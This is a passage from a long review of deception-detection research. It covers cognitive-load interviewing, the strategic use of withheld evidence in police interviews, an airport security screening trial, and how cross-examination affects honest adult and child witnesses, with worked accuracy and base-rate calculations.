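Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013), in *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, began their review with the National Research Council's criticisms of the polygraph and hoped that lessons from its history would inform the new techniques. But the theory behind the load techniques has remained loose. *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (Neequaye, 2022) covered 24 publications and found that researchers kept reusing the same set of justifications for the theory, but not systematically.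 This makes it hard to design a severe test, meaning one that the theory would probably fail if it were false. *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (Neequaye, 2023) examined seven of the justifications, including the claim that liars have to suppress the truth, and concluded that nobody knows how well each one supports the theory.

Unless researchers specify beforehand how much load is right and which memories are easy enough, supporters of the theory can explain almost any failure. They could say of the library experiment, perhaps correctly, that reverse order imposed too much load, or that plans are too hard to describe for the theory to apply.

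Newer experiments have not strengthened the case for imposing cognitive load. Brennan and Hutchison (2026), in *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load*, expected people who are good at controlling their attention to evade detection better when lying under high load. Response times were related to how accurately people detected the lies, but attentional control made no difference to detection, and cognitive load was not related to any of the variables. Vrij's own group still believes in the principle of imposing load but acknowledges that it has had difficulty turning that principle into a valuable technique.

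Interviewers can also become overloaded. In *The Effect of the Interviewer's Cognitive Load on the Quality of the Forensic Interview*, Giorgianni, Vrij and colleagues (2025) compared different ways of presenting an interview. Access to both voice and picture, which they treated as a high load on the interviewer, led to poorer interviews and poorer judgements of truthfulness. An interviewer who has to think up surprising questions while following the answers might therefore benefit less from asking them.

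### Rehearsed lies and mostly true stories

Most liars in these experiments have only a few minutes to prepare and do not know how the interviewer will try to catch them. Real suspects may have weeks to prepare and may have read about the techniques. They could practise telling the story backwards, agree on a seating plan with an accomplice or add plenty of detail. Mac Giolla and Luke say researchers have neglected several practical issues, including the effect of such countermeasures. Brennen and Magnussen expect reasonably sophisticated suspects could learn the criteria used in the police training that produced 90% accuracy.

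Interviewing people again and looking for contradictions, a common way of catching liars, seems to fail when liars rehearse. In earlier experiments by Granhag and Leif Strömwall, liars were at least as consistent as truth tellers. The liars deliberately repeated what they had said before, while the truth tellers tried to remember the event each time and made small mistakes.

*Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* tested a procedure meant to prevent this. Twenty-four students stole a wallet and had to claim that they had been doing harmless tasks in an office, such as playing Tetris. Before the interview, they could ask the experimenter anything about the tasks. Only five of their 215 questions were about minor details that an interviewer might use for a surprise question. Another 24 students really did the tasks. The interviewer told everyone to answer quickly, to increase their cognitive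 load. A week later, a different interviewer repeated the questions without warning.

The thieves gave the same answer in both interviews 71% of the time, compared with 89% for the innocent students. They answered 33% of the questions correctly, while the innocent students answered 84% correctly. They also gave evasive answers such as "I don't know" 28% of the time, compared with 6% for the innocent students. A formula based on consistency classified 69% of the students correctly, one based on evasive answers classified 87.5% correctly, and one based on correct answers classified all 48 students correctly. The interviewers did little better than chance.

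The interviewers' low score does not show that they missed obvious signs. The researchers had not told them what the innocent students had done, so they could not recognise a wrong answer, and no interviewer saw both interviews with the same student. The perfect formula relied on a record of the correct answers, which the interviewers lacked. They could have noticed evasive answers without one, but a liar who knows that "I don't know" looks suspicious can guess instead, and an honest witness with a poor memory may have to say it often. Every student had to answer quickly, so the experiment cannot show whether cognitive load made any difference.

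A liar can avoid much of the difficulty by telling a story that is mostly true. Psychologists call a false element within a true account an embedded lie. Someone who went to the cinema on Tuesday and claims it was Wednesday can describe the evening in reverse order, say where they sat and add detail when asked, because they are remembering a real event.

Something similar may have happened in the library experiment. The liars really were on their way to the library and had to hide only that they planned to steal. On a scale from 1 (all lies) to 7 (all true), they rated their own answers at 3.0 on average, so they apparently thought a fair amount of what they said was true. In Parkhouse and Ormerod's experiment, the liars invented the whole errand and rated themselves at 6.3 on a scale where 7 meant totally deceptive. This difference might help explain why harder questions worked better in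 one experiment than in the other.

To expose an embedded lie, an interviewer has to ask about the part that is false. In the cinema example, the interviewer might ask whether it was raining when the film ended, then compare the answer with the weather records for Wednesday.

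## Experiments in which the interviewer holds back evidence

An interviewer who checks an answer against evidence, such as weather records, fingerprints, witness statements or security footage, learns most if the liar has not seen that evidence first. In the strategic use of evidence (SUE), an interviewer questions a suspect about matters the evidence covers, and reveals the evidence only afterwards. The aim is to see whether the suspect contradicts the evidence, which is called a statement-evidence inconsistency.

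Researchers at the University of Gothenburg developed the technique, and Hartwig reported the first experiments on it in 2005. Many police officers instead presented the evidence first. Interrogators typically did this in the American interrogations that Richard Leo studied in the 1990s, and some police manuals recommended it.

### The order of the questions

Before the interview, the interviewer works out what each piece of evidence shows and how an innocent person might explain it. Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues, including Hartwig and Granhag, say in their 2025 overview *Scientific Interrogation* that the evidence should suggest wrongdoing without proving it. If the evidence were conclusive, the interviewer wouldn't need the technique to establish that the suspect was lying.

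The suspect first gives a free account of the relevant period without hearing about the evidence. The interviewer then asks specific questions that cover the evidence without revealing it. In one of Hartwig's training examples, the police know that someone saw the suspect's car near the scene. The interviewer asks whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like, and whether and where they drove it that day. The interviewer could also ask whether anyone else had borrowed the car, because a suspect who has said no cannot easily claim later that someone else had it.

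The interviewer reveals the evidence only after the suspect has given an account, and then asks, without accusing the suspect, how the evidence fits that account. In late disclosure, the interviewer reveals all the evidence at the end. In gradual disclosure, the interviewer reveals it one piece at a time and may describe each piece vaguely at first. In an example from *Verbal Lie Detection*, the interviewer begins with "We have information telling us that you recently visited the central station" and ends by describing camera footage of the suspect collecting a package there at a particular time. A liar who adjusts the story at each step will contradict earlier versions, which researchers call within-statement inconsistency.

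### Why liars and honest people answer differently

A guilty suspect has to guess what the police know. In a free account, a thief can leave out the shop where the theft took place, but not once the interviewer asks directly whether the thief went there. The thief must then either deny the visit, which evidence could disprove, or admit it, which could tell the police something they didn't know. *Interviewing Suspects in Denial* therefore treats the suspect's beliefs about the interviewer's knowledge as the core of the technique. If the interviewer mentions no evidence, the thief may conclude that there is little and that denial is safe.

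Hartwig compares this with research on conditioning, in which subjects learn to avoid a threat before it arrives and to escape one that is already present. Not mentioning the shop would be avoidance, and denying the visit would be escape. Hartwig acknowledges thinking of this interpretation after seeing the results.

Innocent people tend to be forthcoming, perhaps because they believe that people generally get what they deserve, or because they overestimate how clearly others can see their honesty. In an experiment by Kassin and Norwick, a detective accused students of stealing $100 and told them of their right to silence (described in Sukumar, Wade and Hodgson, 2018, *Truth-tellers stand the test of time and contradict evidence less than liars*). Of the innocent students, 81% agreed to talk, compared with 36% of the guilty ones. Many of the innocent students explained that they had nothing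 to hide.

This theory does not require lying to be mentally tiring, because even a calm liar with a well-rehearsed story has to guess what the police have found. That is an advantage, since experiments on cognitive load have produced weak results.

### Fingerprints on a stolen wallet

Suppose someone steals a wallet from a bag in a bookshop, and the police find it in a bin with a customer's fingerprints on it. The customer may be the thief, or may have picked the wallet up from the floor and put it back on the bag before somebody else stole it. The police can't tell which from the fingerprints alone, because the customer touched the wallet in both cases.

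| | Interviewer reveals the fingerprints first | Interviewer holds the fingerprints back |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | Says they found the wallet on the floor and put it back | Leaves the bookshop out of the free account, then denies having seen or touched a wallet |
| Honest customer | Says they found the wallet on the floor and put it back | Mentions the bookshop, then says they found a wallet on the floor and put it back |
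| Result | Both accounts fit the evidence | Only the thief's account contradicts the evidence |

An interviewer who discloses the evidence early tells the thief what their story needs to explain. The interviewer is then left to judge which customer sounds more sincere, which people do badly.

Before revealing the fingerprints, a careful interviewer would also ask whether the customer had picked anything up in the shop, or had ever handled a wallet like the missing one. A thief who denies all of this can still claim afterwards to have found the wallet on the floor, but only by contradicting an earlier answer. An honest customer who remembers touching the wallet would not have to change their answers.

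### What observers and police trainees could tell

In Hartwig's 2005 experiment, some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop. Others visited the same shop for an innocent task that required them to touch the briefcase. The evidence was true of both groups, because it consisted of witness reports that the student had been in the shop and fingerprints on the briefcase. Experimenters revealed it at either the beginning or the end of the interview.

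When interviewers disclosed the evidence early, liars and truth tellers mentioned it about equally often and seldom contradicted it. When interviewers disclosed it late, liars mentioned it less than truth tellers did and contradicted it more. Other students who watched the recordings were right 60.9% of the time after late disclosure and 42.2% after early disclosure, according to the main text of Hartwig's thesis, which describes 64 suspects and 128 observers. The abstract describes 58 suspects and 116 observers and gives accuracies of 61.7% and 42.9%.

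The gap of about 19 points exaggerates the benefit of late disclosure, partly because observers scored so poorly after early disclosure. The percentages in the main text correspond to 39 correct verdicts out of 64 after late disclosure and 27 out of 64 after early disclosure, as they would if each observer judged one suspect. If so, the two results differ significantly from each other, but neither differs significantly from guessing. Observers of late disclosure recognised 67.6% of the lies but only 53.8% of the truths. This gives a d′ of about 0.55, which is still more than twice the value of about 0.2 for people judging ordinary statements.

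The next study, published in 2006, produced much higher scores. Hartwig and colleagues had 82 police trainees each interview one student about a mock theft. Half first had about three hours of training, in which they learned to plan questions around the evidence and practised on each other. The rest received the same kind of case file and interviewed however they liked.

Trained interviewers were right 85.4% of the time (35 of 41) and untrained ones 56.1% (23 of 41). *Interviewing young adolescent suspects* (Lingwood and Bull, 2013) gives the separate figures for truths and lies, from which d′ can be calculated.

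| Interviewers | Truths right | Lies right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.1% | 55.0% | 0.30 |
| Trained | 85.0% | 85.7% | 2.10 |

Training therefore improved judgments of innocent suspects as much as judgments of guilty ones. Many liars who faced trained interviewers did not realize how badly they were doing; 42% expected to be believed, but only 14% were right. Liars also reported finding the interview more mentally demanding than truth tellers did, but only when the interviewer was trained. Asking about hidden evidence may thus put extra strain on liars even when the interviewer is not trying to impose cognitive load.

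Only 41 interviewers were trained, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%. The training also both changed how they asked questions and taught them why contradictions with the evidence matter. The more a suspect contradicted the evidence, the more likely trained interviewers were to call the suspect a liar, while untrained interviewers showed no significant link. Showing recordings of interviews by trained and untrained interviewers to people with and without the training would help to separate the two effects.

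### Statements change more than verdicts do

Hartwig, Granhag and Luke combined eight studies of the technique in 2014. Liars contradicted the evidence more than truth tellers did, and the gap was wider when interviewers revealed the evidence late. Brennen and Magnussen report the meta-analysis's effect as d = 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.43), where d is a difference in standard deviations. Sukumar and colleagues cite a gap of 1.89 between liars and truth tellers when the evidence was revealed late.

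In *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021) updated the analysis. Guilty suspects again contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones, and did so more after late or gradual disclosure than after early disclosure. Brennen and Magnussen give the effect as g = 1.72 (1.18 to 2.25), where g is a version of d corrected for small samples.

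But Oleszkiewicz and Watson also found signs that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may reflect publication bias. They advise considerable caution about the size of some effects, so the increase from 1.06 to 1.72 is not good evidence that the technique works better than researchers first thought.

These figures measure contradictions in what suspects say, not how often interviewers reach the right verdict. If contradictions followed a bell curve with the same spread among liars and truth tellers, the best possible cut-off would correctly classify 70% of an equal mixture of the two groups with a gap of 1.06 standard deviations, and 83% with a gap of 1.89. Someone judging a real interview also has to notice the contradictions and decide how much weight to give them.

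Results for judges are fewer and vary widely. In a 2010 study by Clemens and colleagues, observers watched interviews with children aged 12 to 14. In a 2016 study by Luke and colleagues, American interviewers, many of them experienced professionals, questioned suspects with or without training in the technique.

| Experiment | Who judged | Accuracy with early disclosure or no training | Accuracy with late disclosure or training |
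|---|---|---|---|
| Hartwig, 2005 | Student observers | 42% | 61% |
| Hartwig and colleagues, 2006 | Police trainees | 56% | 85% |
| Clemens and colleagues, 2010 | Observers of children | 55% | 63% |
| Luke and colleagues, 2016 | American interviewers | 43% | 65% |

The improvement is consistent, but the 85% is not typical. The other three scores for the technique are between 61% and 65%, and two of the four comparison groups scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Luke and colleagues suggest that experienced interviewers may be harder to train because they already have their own methods. If so, the 2016 result is a better guide to how much a short course would help working detectives.

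### Revealing the evidence piece by piece

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether gradual disclosure is better than late disclosure. In studies by Dando, Bull and colleagues, people played a game as either builders working on an Olympic stadium or terrorists who pretended to build it while planning to blow it up. Experienced detectives who interviewed the players, and police officers who watched recordings, judged the players most accurately when interviewers revealed the evidence gradually. But *Strategic disclosure of evidence* (Sukumar, Wade and Hodgson, 2016) also describes an experiment on mock terrorism in which late disclosure produced more signs of lying.

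Lingwood and Bull compared all three timings for revealing the evidence with 54 schoolchildren, half of whom had looked inside a briefcase and had to deny it. Liars contradicted the evidence more than truth tellers did (by 0.98 standard deviations) and left more of it out of their free accounts. The timing affected how much detail the liars gave and whether they mentioned some of the evidence. The children were split into six groups of only about nine, which is too few to rank the timings.

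Interviewers may also use gradual disclosure to get new information. After hearing several pieces of evidence, a suspect may overestimate what the police know and volunteer something the police did not have. An experiment by Tekin and colleagues in 2015 found that mock suspects did reveal more this way, but it included no innocent suspects, so it could not show how innocent people react when they overestimate the evidence against them.

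Later research has confirmed the effect on contradictions. In *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*, Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024) interviewed 101 people by video, all playing a suspect guilty of theft. Late disclosure made them contradict both the evidence and themselves more than early disclosure did, but it made no difference to rapport or to how much new information they gave. The researchers also varied how reliable the evidence was and how closely it tied the suspect to the crime. This did not consistently change how strong the evidence seemed, so the experiment is of little use for judging whether the technique works better with strong or weak evidence. Because everyone played a guilty suspect, the experiment also could not test how well contradictions separate liars from honest people.

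In *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure*, Oleszkiewicz, Madfors and colleagues (2023) gave American investigators a two-day course and had them interview mock suspects before and after it. After the course, the investigators bluffed less, made fewer accusations and asked fewer leading questions. They also obtained more statements that reliably contradicted the evidence. Because the study compared the same investigators before and after the course, practice could explain some of the improvement.

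The reduction in leading questions matters because a suspect's mistake is weak evidence of lying if the interviewer prompted it. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews*, a research review for trainers, warns that overwhelming people with evidence at the start often leads to unreliable statements.

### Is a contradiction worth more than a percentage?

Brennen and Magnussen think holding back evidence is by far the most promising of the methods in which a person judges the speaker, more because of the kind of result it gives than because of its accuracy. Most verbal methods give only a probability. For example, honest people tend to offer more checkable details than liars do, but no scientist can tell a detective how few such details would show that a particular suspect is lying.

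Brennen and Magnussen doubt that even a method with 80% accuracy would be much use to the police. It could not secure a conviction by itself, and they think it would only occasionally help to identify a main suspect among several people. If one interviewee in ten were lying and the method correctly classified 80% of both lies and truths, only 31% of the people it identified as liars would be lying.

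Criterion-Based Content Analysis, a checklist that courts in many countries accept, illustrates the problem. Assessors look for features that should be more common in true accounts, such as unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. With a cut-off that caught 95% of lies, they would also classify 75% of true statements as lies, and reducing that error to 1% would mean catching fewer than 9% of lies.

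Other people can check a contradiction for themselves. If a suspect says they have never been in the bookshop but a camera recorded them there, a jury does not have to trust the detective's intuition or a formula. Brennen and Magnussen conclude that useful methods will be those that trap a liar in a contradiction, though automated systems may become an exception.

When a speaker contradicts evidence that the interviewer held back, the statement and the evidence cannot both be true. Someone still has to decide whether the speaker lied, made a mistake, or is right and the evidence is wrong. That judgment depends partly on how often honest people contradict the same kind of evidence.

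In the earlier meta-analyses that Brennen and Magnussen list, the checklist had an effect of 1.01 and strategic use of evidence had an effect of 1.06, so counting contradictions would have separated liars from truth tellers hardly better than the checklist did. The later figures are 0.74 for the checklist and 1.72 for strategic use of evidence. Assuming bell curves of equal spread, even the effect of 1.89 for late disclosure means that a cut-off that caught 95% of liars would wrongly label about 40% of honest people as liars.

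Brennen and Magnussen also seem too strict when they describe methods with about 70% accuracy as mainly of academic interest. A detective with ten alibis to check could reasonably use a weak indication to decide which to check first, as long as nobody treated it as evidence of guilt.

### When there is no evidence, or it is wrong

The technique works only when the interviewer has independent information about the matter. Brennen and Magnussen note that this makes it unsuitable for screening airport passengers. It suits an investigation with few suspects and time to prepare for each.

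The evidence must also be correct, because an honest person will contradict a false witness statement. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* (van Beek, Bull and Chen, 2021) cites a University of Exeter register of 398 wrongful convictions between 1970 and 2016. Incorrect witness testimony featured in 39% of the cases and false or misleading forensic evidence in 19%.

Van Beek and colleagues tested how interviewers respond when a suspect points out an error in the case file. Fifty police interviewers questioned students about the theft of a teacher's phone, using a file in which one witness's allegation was untrue. The interviewers did not know this, and the students told them the allegation was wrong. Only 11 interviewers actively followed up on the correction. Another 35 gave no clear sign of what they would do with it, and four dismissed it.

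More experienced interviewers and those with full interview training tended to respond less well. The study cannot show why, but van Beek and colleagues point out that investigators often move from testing explanations to building a case. An interviewer who is building a case may mistake a correct denial for another lie.

### Innocent people who contradict the evidence

An honest person can also contradict accurate evidence by forgetting. Sukumar and colleagues tested this in 2018 by sending 118 people into a university bookshop. Some stole a wallet from a bag, while others moved the same bag to look for a hole-punch. All then answered online questions about the visit, either within three days or about two months later, without being told what evidence there was.

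The researchers scored each person from 3 (consistent with all three pieces of evidence) to 9 (inconsistent with all of them). Liars averaged 7.18 and truth tellers 4.50. The gap was nearly as large after two months as shortly after the visit, so forgetting did not eliminate the overall difference.

The fingerprints on the bag were much less useful. Among truth tellers, 39% contradicted that evidence soon after the visit and 63% after two months. The bag had only been in their way, so many may never have noticed it or may have forgotten moving it. Liars also contradicted this evidence more than any other evidence, because it linked them most closely to the theft.

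If every liar denied touching the bag, the chance that a denial was a lie would depend heavily on the proportion of suspects who were liars. This assumption slightly favors the method.

| Share of suspects who are lying | Soon after the visit | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 61% |
| 10% | 22% | 15% |

Sukumar and colleagues then showed each of 237 other people the evidence and one suspect's answers. These judges correctly identified 92% of the liars but also called 46% of the truth tellers liars. For answers given after two months, the figures were 90% and 73%, and the judges' ability to tell liars from truth tellers (d′) fell from about 1.46 to 0.68. The judges called most suspects liars, the reverse of truth bias, even though the researchers had told them that half were honest.

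A live interviewer might have done better than the online questionnaire, which could not follow up an answer. Asking truth tellers whether they had moved anything to reach the hole-punch might have reminded some of them about the bag. Interviewers would also do better to give most weight to facts that an innocent person would probably remember, because failing to recall a visit to the shop is more suspicious than failing to recall a bag that was in the way.

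The experiments also assume that the guilty lie and the innocent tell the truth. But a real suspect may be innocent of the theft and still deny having been in the shop, perhaps to hide an affair or protect a friend. The interviewer would then have caught a lie but could still wrongly conclude that the suspect committed the theft. Brennen and Magnussen therefore recommend treating a contradiction as a reason to investigate further.

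### Suspects who know the tactic

A suspect who knows the technique can refuse to talk until the police disclose their evidence. According to the 2016 article by Sukumar and colleagues, lawyers already tend to recommend this. In one study, defence lawyers read about a suspect arrested for burglary and said what advice they would give. Lawyers who learned about the evidence before the interview mostly gave advice specific to the case, while lawyers who hadn't seen it by then often advised silence or demanded disclosure. Some lawyers use the first interview to learn what evidence the police have, then request a second so that the suspect can answer knowing that evidence.

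A guilty suspect who prefers to talk could imitate an honest one. The thief in the bookshop example might volunteer that they found a wallet on the floor and put it back. This would explain any fingerprints the police had found, but if there were none, the thief would have admitted touching the stolen wallet for no reason. Forewarning therefore weakens the technique, but the suspect can still guess wrong about the evidence. Because the experiments used unprepared students, they cannot show how much forewarning weakens it.

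Lawyers also object that withholding evidence is unfair. They cannot advise a client properly without knowing the case, and an innocent person shocked by unexpected evidence may give confused answers. Psychologists reply that early disclosure can contaminate a confession. If the police have already described the crime, nobody can tell whether a suspect's accurate details come from memory or from the interview.

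Sukumar and colleagues suggest that the police could tell suspects and their lawyers before the interview what type of evidence they have and how good it is, while holding back some critical details. In the bookshop case, they might say that they have clear fingerprints without saying what the fingerprints are on. The thief might then admit to being in the shop, but would still have to decide what to say about the wallet.

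## Field trials and courtroom cross-examination

An interviewer with no evidence to hold back can still ask about things an honest person should know. Security agents at European airports have tried this on ordinary travellers, with a few paid liars hidden among them. Lawyers who cross-examine witnesses usually know much more about the case, but they are trying to win it. Most experiments on cross-examination test how it affects honest people.

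### Lying to airport security

Passengers flying to the United States on an American airline must answer security questions at or before check-in. Under the standard procedure, agents ask everyone the same questions and watch for suspicious signs, such as sweating, agitation or inappropriate clothes. The American government has spent about $200 million a year on officers who look for such signs, according to *Airport Security Measures Aren't Good Enough*, a Live Science article by the psychologist Coral Dando. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office found no evidence that the programme worked.

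Dando and Thomas Ormerod developed an alternative called Controlled Cognitive Engagement and compared it with the standard procedure in a randomised, double-blind trial. Agents using the new method detected 66% of deceptive passengers, while those looking for suspicious signs detected less than 5% (Ormerod and Dando, 2015, *Finding a needle in a haystack*).

The trial included 162 agents at seven major airports, according to Bower in *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*. The researchers randomly assigned 79 of them to a week of classes and a week of on-the-job training. The 77 who passed used the new method for eight months, while the 83 not assigned to training carried on as before.

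The liars were 204 mock passengers. A week before travelling, each received a valid ticket, an itinerary and a false cover story, and the researchers created a matching record in the airline's database. The passengers researched their stories and practised them with an experimenter, then came to the airport dressed for a journey, with passports and suitcases. Each earned £60, plus another £60 for getting past the agent. The agents did not know which passengers were fake.

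In a May 2015 talk on the trial, Ormerod and Dando divided the new interview into three stages. The agent first chats with the passenger to put them at ease and see how they normally behave. The agent then asks open questions, such as "Tell me a little about the family members you may be ...", which commit the passenger to a story. Finally, the agent tests this account with a question the passenger should be able to answer if the story is true. Someone who claims to have studied at Oxford might have to explain how to get from the railway station to the university by public transport. After three rounds of this, the agent either clears the passenger or sends them for further screening.

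An honest passenger can simply answer the questions, but a liar cannot rehearse for all of them because each depends on earlier answers. Ormerod explains in Inside Science's *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (2014) that an unprepared liar realises they ought to know the answer and that the agent knows this too. Agents look for passengers who become evasive or uninformative at that point.

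Dando and Ormerod (2020), in *Aviation security by consent*, analysed recordings of 120 genuine passengers at Heathrow, half of them screened with each method.

| Average per interview | New method | Suspicious signs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the agent | 10 | 27 |
| Words from the passenger | 203 | 26 |
| Separate pieces of information | 18 | 1 |

Passengers in the standard interviews spoke less than one word per question on average, so agents had almost nothing to judge except manner. Both kinds of interview took about three minutes, and passengers rated the new ones as more enjoyable (4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.1).

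### How many alarms would be correct

A method that detects two-thirds of liars could still be of little use if it also stopped many honest people. Bower reports that agents flagged a fraction of 1% of genuine passengers with either method. Nobody knows how many of those passengers were lying.

There was about one mock passenger for every 1,000 genuine ones. The table shows what would happen at three possible false-alarm rates if there were 100 mock passengers and 100,000 genuine ones, all the genuine passengers were honest, and agents watching for suspicious signs caught 5% of the liars.

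| Genuine passengers flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct, new method | Share of alarms that are correct, suspicious signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 40% | 5% |

Even with the new method, most alarms would be false at all three rates. False alarms matter less at an airport than in a police station, because a flagged passenger only goes through more thorough screening. But real attackers are far rarer than the mock passengers were. If one passenger in a million were an attacker and agents flagged 0.5% of everyone else, only about one alarm in 7,600 would be correct.

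The method still separated the two groups unusually well. Catching 66% of liars while flagging 1% of honest passengers corresponds to a d′ of about 2.7. Hartwig's trained police trainees, who had evidence to work with, achieved about 2.1, and people judging ordinary statements achieve about 0.2.

The suspicious-signs method was also at least slightly informative. The University of Sussex's *Airport security study shows fraudsters more likely to be caught through conversation* gives its detection rate as 3%, lower than the 5% in some other accounts. Even at 3%, agents stopped mock passengers at least three times as often as genuine ones. They may have noticed signs of lying, or the mock passengers may have stood out for some other reason.

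### Reasons for caution about the trial

Timothy Levine told Inside Science that the results were "jaw-dropping" if taken at face value, and thought airports should start using the method immediately and keep tracking its performance. Judee Burgoon, who has studied deception for decades and was more hopeful about non-verbal cues, wanted the method validated further first.

Detection with the new method rose from 60% in the first month to 72% in the sixth, while detection with the old one fell from 6% to zero. The University of Westminster's *Making airports safer and kinder* gives 72% as the trial's result, but the published overall figure is 66%. There were 204 mock passengers and 77 trained agents, so each agent can have met only a few mock passengers. The improvement therefore probably came from practising on genuine travellers rather than from learning to recognise the mock ones.

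The trained agents had also just completed a two-week course and switched from reciting questions to holding conversations, which Dando says they enjoyed. Greater motivation might explain some of their advantage, but it is unlikely to explain all of a gap of about 60 percentage points.

Mark Frank, a psychologist at the University at Buffalo, raised a different objection in Bower's article. The mock passengers knew they would not be arrested, so they may not have shown the nervousness a real attacker would. If so, the trial was unfair to the agents who were looking for nervousness. In laboratory experiments, higher stakes have made little difference to how well people detect lies, but no experiment has put liars in the position of someone carrying a bomb.

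The trial also did not test embedded lies, because the mock passengers had to defend a false background. A smuggler travelling under their own name would need to lie only about what was in the suitcase, so a question about Oxford would not help the agent.

Watching how passengers move may still help police decide whom to approach. *Well done! Or how to Avoid Dangers of Pseudoscience* (Krüger, Feijoo-Fernández and Ghelfi, 2025) describes a study at a major Spanish airport in which people involved in illegal activity moved and communicated differently from other airport users. Signs of physiological arousal did not distinguish the two groups. This is not evidence that police can see whether someone is lying.

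Ormerod and Dando have a financial interest in the method, which they were marketing through a company by 2015. Dando has since trained Emirates staff, Romanian air marshals and American agencies in a version of it. British, American and European authorities helped to fund the research, so the trial did not depend on the company's money. Still, a result this far above the rest of the literature needs independent replication.

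No independent team seems to have published one. In *Noncoercive Human Intelligence Gathering* (2019), the same two researchers, Dando and Ormerod, tested an adapted version for obtaining intelligence. Krüger and colleagues, who work for police organisations in Germany, Spain and Switzerland, say that scientific research in civil aviation is scarce and that field research is often classified. Security services may therefore know more about how well the method works than the published evidence shows.

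### What cross-examination does to honest witnesses

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Epstein (2007) explains in *The Great Engine That Couldn't* that this claim rests on the belief that challenging witnesses with leading questions reveals weaknesses in their testimony and character. A leading question suggests its own answer, as in "You never got into the front seat at any stage, did you?"

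That example comes from a real trial and appears in a review by Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012), *Disorder in the courtroom*. Lawyers prefer leading questions because an open question lets the witness say something that damages their case. Legal textbooks advise lawyers to question their own witnesses in a logical order but encourage them to approach topics indirectly with the other side's witnesses. Many lawyers believe that these tactics will not trouble a truthful witness.

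Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, studied 22 students who watched a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone. Others discussed the video with a partner, not knowing that the partner had seen a slightly different version, and picked up errors from each other. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined all of them and tried to change their answers on four points to help an imaginary client.

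Of the 22 witnesses, 73% gave way on at least one of the four points, but none gave way on all four. Overall accuracy fell by 26%. Before the cross-examination, the students who had talked to a partner were less accurate than the others, but afterwards the two groups did not differ. The sample is too small to show that they became equally reliable, but the questioning did not help a listener tell which witnesses had picked up errors.

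Adults are more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but their accuracy can still fall. In a larger online experiment, 151 people answered questions about a mock theft and then, three to five days later, answered a mixture of simple and cross-examination questions about the same details. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. Accuracy fell because about 77% of their original answers had been right. For every 100 original answers, they abandoned about 25 right ones and corrected about 12 wrong ones.

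Questions containing "not" caused more errors, apparently because people were unsure whether to answer yes or no, but leading questions did not reduce accuracy. A comparison group that heard only simple questions also became less accurate, so cross-examination did not cause all of the loss.

The effects on young children are larger. In a 2003 experiment, Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer talked to the children about what had happened and asked four yes-or-no questions. After another eight months, the children watched a recording of that interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong. For example, the interviewer told a child who remembered trying on handcuffs that this hadn't happened and that someone had told the child to say it had.

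Under this pressure, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and 33% changed all of them. They were as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. Their accuracy afterwards was no better than the 50% expected from guessing, even among children who had originally answered everything correctly.

Zajac and Hayne later repeated the experiment with 9- and 10-year-olds. These children were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but they still changed 43% of their right answers, and their accuracy fell considerably.

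Forgetting does not seem to be the main reason. In another experiment, younger children did as badly when cross-examined one to three days after the first interview as when cross-examined eight months after it. A week after the cross-examination, a person who had been on the visit but had not interviewed them asked the original questions again, and the children's accuracy returned to its earlier level. They had apparently given in to the interviewer but still remembered the visit, which a jury that heard only the cross-examination would not know.

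Repeating the original questions can also reduce children's accuracy, but Sarah O'Neill and Zajac found that the drop was several times greater after cross-examination than after repeated questions.

These experiments used scripts, whereas a lawyer in court can adapt to each answer. In one study, experienced trial lawyers examined 12 children aged three to five without a script. An experimenter had earlier asked the children repeated suggestive questions about an event. Many of the children who had formed false beliefs became accurate under cross-examination, though the overall improvement was not statistically significant. Cross-examination may therefore correct some mistakes that earlier questioning caused.

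Children also change their testimony in real trials. Zajac and colleagues describe transcripts of sexual abuse cases in which 75% of witnesses aged 5 to 13 changed at least one part of their account, and some withdrew the allegation. Researchers cannot tell from the transcripts which version was true. Some children might stick to their account because a trial is serious, but a long cross-examination gives them more time to become confused or tired.

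### Does cross-examination expose liars?

An honest witness who yields under cross-examination does not refute Wigmore. Epstein argues that cross-examination works best on witnesses who are untruthful or who know something they have not admitted. Most eyewitnesses who identify the wrong person sincerely believe what they say and are hiding nothing, so the lawyer has no lie to uncover.

*False Accuracy in Criminal Trials* uses the film *A Few Good Men* to illustrate the most effective cross-examination technique, which is to get a witness to commit to a claim before revealing the contradiction. In the film, a defence lawyer gets a colonel to insist repeatedly that nobody would ever defy his orders. The colonel has also testified that he had to order a marine's removal from the base for the marine's own protection. If his men always obeyed him, an order to leave the marine alone should have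 been enough. Interviewers who use evidence strategically follow the same sequence.

In theory, liars should find cross-examination difficult. Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence, Procedure, and the Upside of Cognitive Error*, argues that trials separate sincere from insincere testimony by relying on the limits of human mental capacity. Real people can't work out every consequence of a false story in advance, as a perfect liar could, so they may contradict themselves.

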